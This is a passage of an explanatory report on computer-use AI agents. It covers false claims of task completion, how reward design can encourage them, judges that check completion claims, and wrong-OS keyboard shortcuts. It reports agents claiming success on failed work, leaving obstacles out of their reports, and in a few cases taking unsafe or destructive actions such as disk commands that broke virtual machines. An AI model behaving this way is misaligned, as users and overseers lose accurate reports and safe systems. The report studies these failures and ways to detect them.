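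One impossible request was to create a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space that the operating system uses as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. Claude Sonnet 4 noted in its reasoning that the request was unsafe and unrealistic, but still typed 20,000 into the size field because the user had asked for it. Some agents failed in the graphical tool and then tried powerful disk commands in a terminal, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start.

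The judge scored intentions and actions, so the 80.8% does not measure how often agents falsely claimed completion. An agent could press on with an impossible task and still report at the end that it had failed. The researchers also refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the rate on ordinary requests should be much lower. Newer models may behave differently.

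The study shows how an agent becomes likely to make a false claim. It keeps working when it should have stopped, and it may then settle for something close to the request. In the blind-user study, agents settled for less even on tasks that could be done. When a user wanted custom margins, agents sometimes chose Word's preset Normal or Narrow setting instead. GPT-5 chose a common default over the user's actual requirement in 11.4% of its unsuccessful attempts.

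Shayegani and colleagues also tried telling the agent to pause before each step and reflect on the context and its past actions. This reduced Claude Opus 4's rate of blind intentions from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse.

### What training rewards

Developers can train an agent by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the runs that succeed. If they take the reward from a final-state check, a false claim of completion may cost the agent nothing. Suppose that the check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and that an agent is about to stop. Let $p$ be the probability that its work would pass. Let $q$ be the probability that the task is impossible, in which case only a report of failure passes. Claiming completion then earns $p$ on average, and reporting failure earns $q$. The agent does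 better by claiming completion whenever

$$p > q.$$

If the agent is sure that the task is possible, $q$ is zero and even a 5% chance of success is enough. An honest admission of failure earns the same zero as a false claim. If the developer instead subtracted a penalty $c$ for each false claim, claiming completion would earn $p - c(1-p)$. On a possible task, it would then pay only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

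With a penalty of 1, the agent would need to be more than 50% sure.

This argument about incentives doesn't show that any particular model learned to make false claims this way, and a developer may reward other things as well.

A different incentive arises when another model grades the run by reading it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well five such judges could spot false claims of success by agents that work through text and software tools. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random run that is not a false success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge scored above 0.65 on customer-service conversations, even with the full task specification, or above 0.54 on another benchmark, AppWorld. Simple detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and 0.95, respectively.

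In the customer-service runs, the judges relied on confident closing language instead of verified changes. If a developer used such a judge to assign rewards, training would favour agents that end with a confident statement, whether or not it is true. The evidence for this cause is indirect because Advani studied judges and finished runs, not the effects of training.

Judges can also err against the agent. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had agents copy files between storage sites and asked Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the records. It accepted none of the 23 failed runs but also withheld approval from 20 of the 33 successful ones, so training with that judge would reward something other than the agent's confidence.

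Advani's results also suggest that training can't be the only cause. In most of the customer-service settings, false claims of success made up 45–48% of the failures. In the telecom setting, where the simulated user also acts on the system, they made up 3%. A fixed habit of claiming success would not produce such a large difference.

A model's written reasoning could provide more direct evidence if it mentions how the model will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on such reasoning, which it calls verbalized metagaming. The strongest test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one loses reward for false claims, and then compare their reports on failed tasks.

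### Mistaken beliefs, unchecked claims and omitted obstacles

Researchers often call a false completion "hallucinated", but the word can cover three things. The agent may have a mistaken belief because it misread the evidence or received false evidence. It may make an unchecked claim, with no evidence about the result. Or it may meet an obstacle and omit it from its report.

The most direct way to tell them apart is to compare the agent's report with what it had seen beforehand. Orzechowski and colleagues did this for the file-copying task. Seven models attempted it eight times each, and the file had to reach the other site within 30 seconds. In 21 of the 56 runs, the agent reported success although the file had not arrived in time:

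| What the agent had read before reporting success | Runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing had arrived at the destination | 6 |
| The service had accepted the copying job, but the destination still held no data | 5 |
| The file had arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The folder contained some data, which the agent took for the file | 4 |
| The agent had not looked | 1 |

Only one of the 21 was plainly an unchecked claim. In nine runs, the agent took an accepted job or a folder's total size as evidence that the file had arrived, which fits a mistaken belief. In five, the file arrived late, but the original instructions had not included the deadline. The remaining six are the best candidates for an omitted obstacle, because the agent had seen that the destination was empty and still reported success. Even these are uncertain, since the agent may have expected the file to arrive a moment later or failed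 to take in what it read.

The task ran on a data service that returns clear text, so the proportions may be very different for an agent that reads screenshots. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that false claims come mainly from agents that never check the outcome.

In a further comparison, the researchers gave one group of agents the exact destination, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. Failed runs fell from 23 of 56 to 8 of 56, but the agents still reported success in six of those eight. Better information mostly helped them do the task and made their reports on failed runs only somewhat more reliable.

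*CANDID* (2026) describes a system for small computer-use agents that run on the user's own machine. When the agent proposes "done", the system asks it several more times what to do from the same point in the run. Sometimes the answers vary between "done", waiting and clicking something. This disagreement suggests that the agent was unsure the task was done, rather than firmly mistaken. Agreement is harder to interpret, because an agent that has misread the screen may misread it the same way every time.

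A researcher could also show the agent clear evidence of the failure and ask for a new report. An agent that was mistaken should correct itself, but one that had already seen the evidence and left it out may write a report that is no better.

An agent's written reasoning can reveal an obstacle that its final message omits. However, agents don't always act on their reasoning. In one run from the blind goal-directedness study, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, named a safer setting, and then typed the insecure one. An agent may therefore be aware of a problem even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

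Recent OpenAI models show that a developer who counts only invented results can miss a rise in unreported obstacles. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary of the September system card, reports that GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's November release page for its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

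OpenAI also reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models often had the information and could report it when told to. Such an instruction would help much less when an agent mistakes an unsaved file for a saved one.

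## Checking a claim of completion before accepting it

Developers can require an agent to support its claim of completion before the run ends. The simplest method is to tell the agent in the prompt to check its work. Other methods, which tend to cost more, require more evidence: a new screenshot, a second model's approval, or a direct reading of the saved file.

### Reminders and fresh screenshots

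Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results. It suggests prompting the model to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what the screenshot shows and whether the step worked, and only then move on. A developer can later compare these sentences with the screenshots.

A reminder only helps if the model follows it. The agents in Yin and colleagues' browser study were given one and still often declared failed runs finished. The harness can at least ensure that the model receives a current screenshot. Claude often returns several actions at once and typically ends the batch with a screenshot request. If it doesn't, Anthropic advises developers to attach a screenshot to the last result. The model can also zoom in on a region at full resolution to read small text, such as a file name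 or status bar.

A fresh screenshot is more useful if the agent has been told what to look for. VLAA-GUI, the framework that Han and colleagues tested on OSWorld, gives its agent a rule for each type of action. After a click, a new dialog box, tab or highlight should appear. After an export, there should be a new file in the folder, a success message or a changed title bar. If nothing has changed, the agent must wait and check again before repeating the action, because the screen may not have updated yet.

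With all of these measures, the agent still judges its own work.

### A judge that sees only the final screen

A completion judge is a second model call that accepts or rejects the agent's claim before the run ends. Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, tested a simple judge that receives the task and the final screenshot and returns "done" or "not done" with a short reason. If the result is "not done", the agent receives the reason and tries once more from where it stopped.

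The researchers wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in Mac applications, 1,260 in all. Three agents attempted them: Claude Computer Use, OpenAI Operator and UI-TARS. Five models then judged whether the agents had completed the tasks, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate judge for each agent, with 69% to 73% of its verdicts correct. The least accurate, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, was correct 52% to 61% of the time. Guessing would score 50% if the agent had completed half of its tasks, so the weakest judge may have been little better than guessing.

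Even so, the feedback and second attempt raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms, which would take an agent from completing 40% of its tasks to about 51%. The baseline was a single attempt without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the judge's explanation.

In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) then tested the same five judges on established benchmarks. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the benchmark's result on 91% of macOSWorld tasks, but only 77% on OSWorld and 71% on Windows Agent Arena. The judges also disagreed with each other more on those last two benchmarks. The researchers note that a final screenshot may not show background effects or hidden settings, and they suggest treating disagreement between judges as a sign that more evidence is needed. Current models should read screens better than these old ones, but they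 still can't see what the screenshot leaves out.

### VLAA-GUI's checker

VLAA-GUI's checker looks at more than the final screen. It starts work at the beginning of the run and follows these steps:

1. The agent turns the instruction into one to three success criteria that it can observe on the screen. If a requirement isn't visible, the agent looks for a visible sign of it. It marks any exact value, such as a font size or colour code, for a stricter check.
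2. At every step, the agent compares each criterion with the evidence so far. For an exact value, it must cite the value as it appears on the screen or in the output of code.
3. When every criterion has passed and the screen is stable, with no loading indicator or open menu, the agent proposes to stop.
4. A separate call to the same model acts as completion judge. It rereads the original instruction and examines the current screenshot and the recent history.
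5. If the judge rejects the claim, the harness adds its reasons and the missing evidence to the agent's history, and the run continues.

To write the stopping rule as a formula, let $b_t$ be the agent's record of the task and run at step $t$, and $o_t$ the current observation. Let $v_k(b_t)$ be 1 if the evidence satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $u(o_t)$ be 1 if the screen is stable. The judge's verdict on instruction $g$ is $J(g, o_t, b_t)$, with 1 for acceptance. The agent may declare success only when

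$$u(o_t)\cdot\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k(b_t)\right)\cdot J(g,o_t,b_t)=1.$$

A single zero keeps the run going, unless the agent reports failure or runs out of steps.

The judge rereads the instruction because the agent may have left a requirement off its list. The judge's prompt instructs it to "prefer false negatives over false positives", meaning it should reject a claim when in doubt. It must see confirmation that a file was saved or an email sent. If the judge accepts a claim but also lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure", the harness changes the verdict to a rejection.

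Han and colleagues follow one OSWorld task through this process. The user says the slide number in a LibreOffice presentation is barely visible and asks the agent to make it red. The agent changes the colour on one master slide, a template that controls how other slides look, and claims completion. The judge rejects the claim because the slide number is still grey and the file is unsaved.

The agent then uses a search tool to look up how to make the change and finds that a presentation can have several master slides, each of which needs the same edit. It finds a second one, named OBJECT, applies the colour to both and claims completion again. The judge finds the colour correct but rejects the claim because the file is still unsaved. The agent presses Control+S, and the judge accepts the third claim. Without the judge, the run would have ended with the wrong colour and an unsaved file.

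### Results and costs of the checker

The researchers ran VLAA-GUI with and without the checker on 361 OSWorld tasks:

| Model | Step budget | False claims, without → with checker | Share of claims that were correct | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 73 → 63 | 74.7% → 78.2% | +2.5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 98 → 86 | 70.9% → 74.4% | +2.6 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 105 → 91 | 69.6% → 73.5% | +2.9 points |
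| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 63 → 28 | 75.5% → 84.3% | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 97 → 72 | 70.6% → 74.6% | −2.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 102 → 100 | 69.8% → 70.3% | +1.4 points |

The published percentages imply that, with Sonnet and 100 steps, the checker reduced failed runs from 110 to 99 and false claims of success from 105 to 91. False claims fell mainly because the checker helped the agent finish more tasks. With the checker, the agent still claimed success in 92% of its failed runs.

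Gemini's results at 15 steps show that a checker can make claims of completion more reliable but the agent less useful. False claims fell by 35, but correct claims also fell, from about 194 to 150, so a user would get fewer finished tasks.

Han and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra actions that checking requires. For example, an agent may have to open a properties window to show the judge an exact font size. After a rejection, it has to do more work. If a task takes 12 actions and the checks take another five, the agent can't finish within 15 steps. Gemini needs more actions than Sonnet even without checks, so it has fewer to spare. A wrongful rejection can also lead the agent to keep changing work that was correct.

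In a test on 60 OSWorld tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 100 steps, adding only the checker to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 27.3 and the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89. The success rate rose from 65.1% to 67.2%. The full system, which also has a search tool and a mechanism for breaking out of repeated actions, averaged 19.7 actions and 47 calls per task and succeeded on 77.2% of tasks. Rejecting a claim of completion probably adds less work when the agent has a way to find out what to do next.

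The differences of two or three points in the table amount to about ten tasks, and repeated runs of the same agent can differ. Gemini's result at 100 steps is especially uncertain. Its published success rate rose with the checker, but the published percentages for false claims imply slightly more failed runs with the checker (116) than without it (111). Gemini's loss at 15 steps is about 40 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

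The checker made a larger difference on Windows Agent Arena, a set of 154 Windows tasks. With Gemini and 50 steps, removing it lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 51.3% overall and from 32.6% to 11.6% on office tasks. Adding the checker to another agent, CoAct-1, raised its score on the 60 OSWorld tasks from 65.1% to 68.9%.

### Agreement bias

VLAA-GUI's judge had strict instructions, yet most failed runs still ended with an accepted false claim. One likely reason is agreement bias, the tendency of model judges to approve the behaviour they are shown. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias on about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks with images. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent put the first search result in the cart without comparing prices, and the judge wrote a justification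 for approving the run. In another case, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the run supported.

The researchers report separately how often a judge accepts successful runs and how often it rejects failed ones. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the agent UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld:

| Method of judging | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | All verdicts correct |
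|---|---|---|---|
| One call with written reasoning | 97% | 63% | 71% |
| Majority vote of eight calls | 97% | 62% | 69% |
| Model's built-in thinking mode | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Two-stage method | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Two-stage method with thinking mode | 91% | 86% | 87% |

The agent succeeded on only 22% of these tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have been right 78% of the time. The single-call judge was right only 71% of the time, even though it recognised nearly every success. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's success rate.

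Majority voting doesn't help because the errors are systematic. If a judge is more likely than not to approve a particular failed run, eight votes will usually approve it too. Using a judge from a different model family doesn't remove the bias either. Stronger judges are less biased. Across both benchmarks, GPT-5 rejected 78% of failed runs, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Andrade and colleagues noticed that the same models can often describe correctly what a good run should look like. Their remedy, self-grounded verification, has the model write this description before it sees what the agent did. Leaving out the wording of the prompts, the two stages are

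$$\hat{k} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, s_0), \qquad \hat{r} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, \hat{k}).$$

In the first stage, the model receives only the task $q$ and the opening screenshot $s_0$, and writes a description $\hat{k}$ of what completing the task should involve. If the task is to find the cheapest product, this might include sorting by price. In the second stage, the model receives the full run $\tau$ and its own description, and gives a verdict $\hat{r}$. The stages have to be separate calls because when one call does both, the model tends to fit the description to what the agent did.

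For GPT-5, the method raised the share of failed runs rejected from 78% to 87%, while the share of successful runs accepted fell only from 86% to 85%. The loss was larger in some other cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, the judge rejected 71% of failed runs instead of 47%, but accepted only 84% of successful ones instead of 90%. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the benchmark comes from lenient benchmark checks. If an agent buys the first result and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark passes the run, but the stricter judge may reject it because the agent never compared prices.

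The method also helped agents complete more tasks when the judge supervised them during the run. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 22% of OSWorld tasks alone, 24% with an ordinary judge and 27% with the two-stage judge, which checked the agent's progress every five steps. On VisualWebArena, the two-stage judge raised an agent's success rate from 45% to 54% but more than doubled token use.

### What a judge's errors mean for the user

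A judge checking a claim of completion can accept failed work (a false acceptance) or reject good work (a false rejection), and developers can often reduce one error only by allowing more of the other. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found this tradeoff in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, which compared judges with human labels on 140 web tasks. Switching the existing WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut false acceptances from 45% to 10% of failed runs but raised false rejections from 24% to 44% of successful runs.

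Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, did better on failed runs. It writes its criteria from the task alone, then finds the most relevant screenshots of the run for each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims. It accepted only 1% of failed runs but rejected 32% of successful ones. On a second set of 106 runs, the figures were 8% and 31%. Some of these rejections may have been justified. When the annotators of the second set read the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

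With a judge, as without one, the value of a "done" to the user also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 700 and claims to have completed them all, and the user sees only the claims that the judge accepts. A judge with the error rates of Andrade and colleagues' single-call method on OSWorld accepts 97% of the 700 successes, or 679, and 37% of the 300 failures, or 111. The user sees 790 claims, of which 86% are true. The same calculation for other judges, and for an agent that completes only 200 of the tasks, gives:

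| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | "Done" is true, 700 successes | Good results rejected, 700 successes | "Done" is true, 200 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0 | 20% |
| Single call | 37% | 3% | 86% | 21 | 40% |
| Two-stage method | 19% | 8% | 92% | 56 | 55% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 99% | 224 | 94% |

For the more capable agent, the two-stage judge may be the best compromise, since the Universal Verifier would send back 224 good results to remove another 54 bad ones. For the agent that usually fails, only the strictest judge makes a claim of completion trustworthy. The right balance also depends on the task. A user about to send a payment would probably accept more false rejections than one changing a desktop background.

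These rates come from different agents and tasks, so the table illustrates the trade-off and doesn't rank the judges. Its figures also hold only if each run gets one verdict. In VLAA-GUI, a rejected agent can try again, which gives the judge more chances to accept failed work. If a judge accepts 37% of bad results and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of three bad submissions is $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%. Real verdicts on the same task aren't independent, but repeated attempts may partly explain why VLAA-GUI's checker raised the share of true claims by only about four points with Sonnet.

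An agent can still succeed after a false rejection if it has steps left. In the VisualWebArena experiment, the two-stage judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of the tasks. The agent still succeeded on most of these, and only 0.8% of all tasks turned from success into failure.

Some judges rarely accept incomplete runs or reject successful ones. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for hybrid agents, three annotators rescored 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. They found that 475 of the accepted runs were full successes and five were partial ones. Only 25 of the rejected runs had fully succeeded.

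### Reading the file or setting directly

A judge that works from screenshots can't confirm what a program wrote to disk. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge, VAGEN, access to the machine after the agent has stopped. VAGEN starts with the evidence that is easiest to obtain, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to decide, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands, executes Python code or operates the screen itself, for example to inspect a file's properties or open a settings page.

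The researchers tested VAGEN on OSWorld runs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and judge. A judge that saw only the task and final screenshot agreed with human labels on 73.8% of runs. One that saw the last 15 screenshots reached 83.7%, and VAGEN reached 92.9%. VAGEN did better on both false acceptances and false rejections. Of the runs it accepted, 94.0% were successes, and it accepted 95.2% of all successful runs. More evidence can therefore reduce false acceptances without adding false rejections.

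Most of the improvement from access to the machine came from operating the screen. VAGEN scored 83.1% against the benchmark's own checks, which wrongly fail some good runs. It scored 82.0% without commands and Python, 79.4% without control of the screen, and 78.5% without any of these tools. The commands mainly reduced the number of steps and screenshots the judge needed.

Inspecting a run takes many steps. VAGEN averaged 17.4, compared with 28.5 for the agent that had done the task. A judge that can click and run commands might also alter the work it is inspecting, so the researchers barred VAGEN from writing files or changing settings when they had it judge the same run several times.

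Direct access to the saved result doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *SCALECUA* (2026) uses programs to check automatically generated tasks, and expert reviewers agreed with the programs' verdicts on 82.5% of 160 runs. A program can read a cell's value correctly and still test for the wrong value or reject another valid solution.

The timing of the check also matters. In an example task from *SCALECUA*, the harness brings the application to the front, saves the file itself and waits for the save to finish before the checking program reads it. This avoids judging a half-written file, but an agent that forgot to save can still pass.

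## Keyboard shortcuts from the wrong operating system

An agent can also fail to save a file because it presses the wrong keys. Control+S saves a document in most Windows and Linux programs. On a Mac the shortcut is Command+S, and Control+S usually does nothing. An agent used to Windows and Linux may press Control+S on a Mac, see no error, and report the file as saved.

Most shortcuts combine a letter with a modifier key, such as Control, Command, Alt or the Windows key, which the user holds down while pressing the letter. These are the usual defaults, though users and programs can change them:

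| Action | Windows | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Control+C | Control+C | Command+C |
| Save | Control+S | Control+S | Command+S |
| Select all | Control+A | Control+A | Command+A |
| Close window | Alt+F4 | Alt+F4 | Command+W |
| Copy text in a terminal | Control+Shift+C | Control+Shift+C | Command+C |
| Interrupt a command in a terminal | Control+C | Control+C | Control+C |

Windows and Linux use the same shortcut in every row here, but they differ in some programs. In the code editor VS Code, the shortcut for formatting a file is Shift+Alt+F on Windows and Control+Shift+I on Linux. Shortcuts can also differ between programs on the same machine. In LibreOffice Calc, Alt+Enter fills all the selected cells with the formula the user has just typed, but in Microsoft Excel it starts a new line inside one cell.

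### What a wrong shortcut does

A shortcut from the wrong operating system often does nothing, and the harm comes later. If an agent on a Mac presses Control+C to copy a paragraph, the clipboard keeps its old contents, and the next paste inserts those instead.

A wrong shortcut can also trigger a different command. In most Mac text fields, Control+A moves the cursor to the start of the paragraph instead of selecting all the text. An agent that presses it to replace the title "Draft" with "Final report" ends up with "Final reportDraft". Control-clicking a link opens a new tab on Windows and Linux, but a context menu on a Mac. Mac shortcuts can also fail on Windows, where the Windows key takes the place of Command. Command+S saves a file on a Mac, but Windows+S opens the search panel.

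In a terminal, some of the same keys have older meanings that are nearly the same across systems. Control+C interrupts the running command, so an agent that tries to copy output with it may stop an installation halfway. Control+S can freeze the display, making a working command look stuck, until someone presses Control+Q. Control+Z suspends the running program, whereas in a word processor on Windows or Linux it means "undo".

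People find this confusing as well. In *Terminal Lucidity*, MacInnis, Baysal and Lanza (2025) studied 1,489 questions about terminals on the forum Unix & Linux Stack Exchange. They note that few users understand how terminals control running programs, and that a program can override the usual behaviour. Many people also run a multiplexer, which splits one terminal into several, and often ask how to change its shortcuts because they clash with other programs' shortcuts. An agent may not be able to tell from a screenshot which of these programs will act on a key press.

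### The path of a key press

A shortcut goes through four stages. The model outputs the key names, the harness translates them, the operating system delivers the key press, and the application in focus (the one currently receiving keyboard input) interprets it.

The model chooses which keys to press, and it may choose the wrong modifier or press keys when it should be typing text. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which measured the speed of agents on several benchmarks, found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview at its lowest reasoning setting repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it. At that setting, the model averaged 56 steps per OSWorld task and scored 33.6%, compared with 32.5 steps and 57.6% at the medium setting.

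OpenAI's models may output key names such as CTRL, ALT, META and ARROWLEFT, which the harness translates into key presses. META needs particular care because it usually stands for Command on a Mac and the Windows key on a Windows machine. If the mapping is wrong, the harness can press the wrong key or none, even when the model chose correctly.

Shortcuts that involve the mouse also depend on timing, because the harness has to hold the modifier key down during the click. For this reason, OpenAI's tool attaches the modifier to the mouse action. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a harness for the model Qwen3.5 released Control before clicking, so the application received an ordinary click.

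**The operating system delivers the key press.** It handles some shortcuts itself, such as Command+Tab, which switches between programs on a Mac. Other software can also intercept the keys. Li and colleagues ran into this in *WindowsWorld*, whose machines had a Chinese input method, a program that converts phonetic spellings in Latin letters into Chinese characters.

The harness used PyAutoGUI, a Python library that simulates the mouse and keyboard and enters text one key at a time. The input method treated these key presses as phonetic Chinese, which triggered unintended system shortcuts, prevented files from opening and corrupted text. In one run, parts of a Python program came out in Chinese, which can happen even when the model chooses the right text.

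The application in focus interprets the key press, so a correct shortcut acts on the wrong document if the wrong window is in focus. In another *WindowsWorld* run, the agent copied data from Excel to paste into Word, but it failed to switch programs and pasted the data back into the spreadsheet.

A correct shortcut can fail even in the right program. Fu and colleagues describe a run in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program, in which GPT-5.4 pressed Command+A to replace a table's title. The shortcut did not select all of the old text, and the agent produced titles such as "Tabatable 111le 1".

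### An example of a save that never happens

Suppose a settings file is open in VS Code on a Mac. The user asks an agent to change a port number from 8080 to 9090 and save the file.

1. The agent selects the old number and types 9090, which appears on the screen.
2. The model asks for Control+S.
3. The harness translates the keys correctly, and macOS delivers them to VS Code.
4. The Mac version of VS Code doesn't save on Control+S, so the file on disk stays as it was.
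5. The next screenshot shows 9090, just as it would after a successful save.
6. The agent outputs its completion action and reports that it changed the number and saved the file.
7. The final-state check reads the file from disk and finds 8080.

The screenshot does contain one clue, a small dot that VS Code shows on a file's tab while the file has unsaved changes. Command+S would have made the dot disappear, but the agent has to notice the dot and know what it means. If the user has turned on automatic saving, the task succeeds despite the wrong shortcut, and the mistake goes unnoticed.

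### Telling a model error from a harness error

An unsaved file doesn't show which stage went wrong. To find out, a developer has to compare the keys the model asked for with the keys the application received. In the example above, the possible results are:

| Model asked for | Application received | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Control+S | Control+S | The model's choice of keys, or the prompt behind it |
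| Command+S | Control+S | The harness, or the software that runs the virtual machine |
| Command+S | Nothing | A lost key press, or the wrong window in focus |
| Command+S | Command+S | The application, for example an open dialog box that blocks saving |

Aggarwal and colleagues built a test suite, CUA-AutoDebug, for this kind of comparison. Its main part is a small desktop application that records every key press and mouse action it receives. The researchers first send prepared actions to the virtual machine without using a model. If the application records the wrong input, the fault lies in the machine or the software that controls it.

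They then add the model and its harness and give a simple instruction, such as clicking a coloured square. They count a wrong request from the model as a model error, and a correct request that the harness carries out incorrectly as a harness error. For shortcuts that the operating system handles itself, the suite records the key presses before they would reach an application.

The catalogue has 100 cases, six of which the tested interface did not support. The researchers ran the other 94 five times each, using PyAutoGUI over a remote connection. Eighty-three cases passed and 11 failed:

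- Five failures involved characters missing from the default keyboard mapping, such as accented letters, which the software left out.
- Four involved named keys. Requests for the Menu key and the keypad's Enter key, for example, produced no key press.
- One involved a symbol that needs Shift. A request to type "<" produced ">".
- One involved the name of a shell variable. The command shell replaced the name with a file path before it reached the application.

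After the researchers corrected these errors, all 94 cases passed in all five repetitions.

In the harness tests, the Gemini harness also typed the names of the F5 and Page Down keys as text instead of pressing them, and it scrolled up when the model issued a command to scroll down. A model also made a clear error of its own by describing a triple-click but issuing a double-click command.

None of the reported errors is a shortcut from the wrong operating system. The tests on the virtual machine could not have found one, because they check only whether the requested keys arrive. Pressing Control+S on a Mac would pass these tests. To catch the mistake, a developer would need a test that gives a goal, such as "save this file", and then checks whether the file was saved.

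The label "model error" can also be misleading. If the prompt for a Mac agent gives only Control shortcuts as examples and the model outputs one, the developer may be able to fix the error by changing the prompt.

### Why an agent might choose the wrong modifier

One likely cause is the balance of training data. Windows and Linux share most common shortcuts, so examples from either system train a model to use Control. If those examples greatly outnumber the Mac ones, the model may default to Control when the operating system is unclear. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the share of training data from each system.

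In *GUI KNOWLEDGE BENCH*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that models often make a related mistake, confusing clicks, double-clicks and right-clicks on desktop computers. They offer a similar explanation, that the confusion arises partly because operating systems and applications treat these actions differently. The models in their test gave a single answer based on learned patterns, so they could not try a double-click after a single click failed, as a person would.

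The prompt may also fail to correct the habit. Most of the MacAgentBench prompts for screen-only agents say little or nothing about the system:

| Prompt for | Mention of macOS | Wording about keys or windows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only in a note about a right-click bug | No example of a shortcut |
| Qwen3-VL, GUI-Owl-1.5 | None | An action that presses keys in order, with no example |
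| UI-TARS | None | A shortcut action with no example |
| OpenCUA | None | Describes the window buttons as "-", "[]" and "X" |
| InternVL3.5, ScaleCUA | Names macOS as the platform | Gives Ctrl-Shift-C as its example of a shortcut |
| Agent S3 framework | Has a slot for the current system | Prefers shortcuts to clicks, and forbids Command+Tab on a Mac |

OpenCUA's description of the window buttons fits a typical Windows or Linux window, whereas a Mac window has three coloured circles in its top left corner. The InternVL3.5 and ScaleCUA prompt is the most clearly inconsistent, because it names macOS but illustrates shortcuts with Control. Its example only explains what the function does, so a capable model may not treat it as advice. OpenAI's guide also has an example in which Control-click opens a link in a new tab.

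A model can often recognise a Mac from the menu bar or the window buttons. GPT-5.4 correctly pressed Command+A in Numbers, although its prompt mentioned macOS only in connection with the right-click bug. So a model doesn't always use the wrong modifier when its prompt fails to state which system it is controlling. Fu and colleagues did not test how much the wording matters, but a researcher could run the same agent with and without a sentence naming the system and count the wrong modifiers.

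### How common the mistake is

These studies do not show how often agents use shortcuts from the wrong system. GUI Knowledge Bench comes closest to testing whether models know the right ones. It has 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms: Windows, Linux, macOS, Android, iOS and the web. In the shortcut questions, the model sees one screenshot from before a key press and one from after, and has to choose the keys that caused the change. The wrong options come from a list of common shortcuts.

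The best models, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 60.31% of the questions in this category correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 45.75%. The category also covers where to click, what to type, and how to drag or scroll, so a model could know every shortcut and still score badly. Shi and colleagues give their main results by type of knowledge, not by platform, so the scores don't show whether models know Mac shortcuts less well than Windows ones. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

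Fu and colleagues' analysis of failed runs on Macs has no category for shortcuts from the wrong operating system. Their examples include a correct Mac shortcut that didn't work, but no case in which an agent pressed Control instead of Command.

Using the wrong system's shortcuts could still be a common mistake, because it can be recorded as another kind of failure. An agent that keeps pressing a shortcut with no effect could be classified under repeated actions or under runs that exhaust the step limit. If it tries a save shortcut once and then claims success, the run looks like any other missed save. To count these errors, researchers would have to compare each recorded key press with what the agent was trying to do.

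### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to name the operating system in the prompt and use examples from that system. Adding other knowledge to the prompt may also help. Shi and colleagues gave the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B a written plan for each OSWorld task, and its success rate rose from 24.8% to as much as 30.8%. The plans covered whole tasks on Linux, so this result only indirectly supports adding a list of shortcuts. Naming the system also doesn't account for differences between programs, such as what Alt+Enter does in Calc and in Excel.

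The harness could translate shortcuts automatically, but replacing Control with Command in every shortcut the agent sends on a Mac would create new errors. Control+S would correctly become Command+S, but in a terminal Control+C would become Command+C, and the agent could no longer interrupt a command. Control+Tab already switches browser tabs on a Mac, but it would become Command+Tab, which switches to another program.

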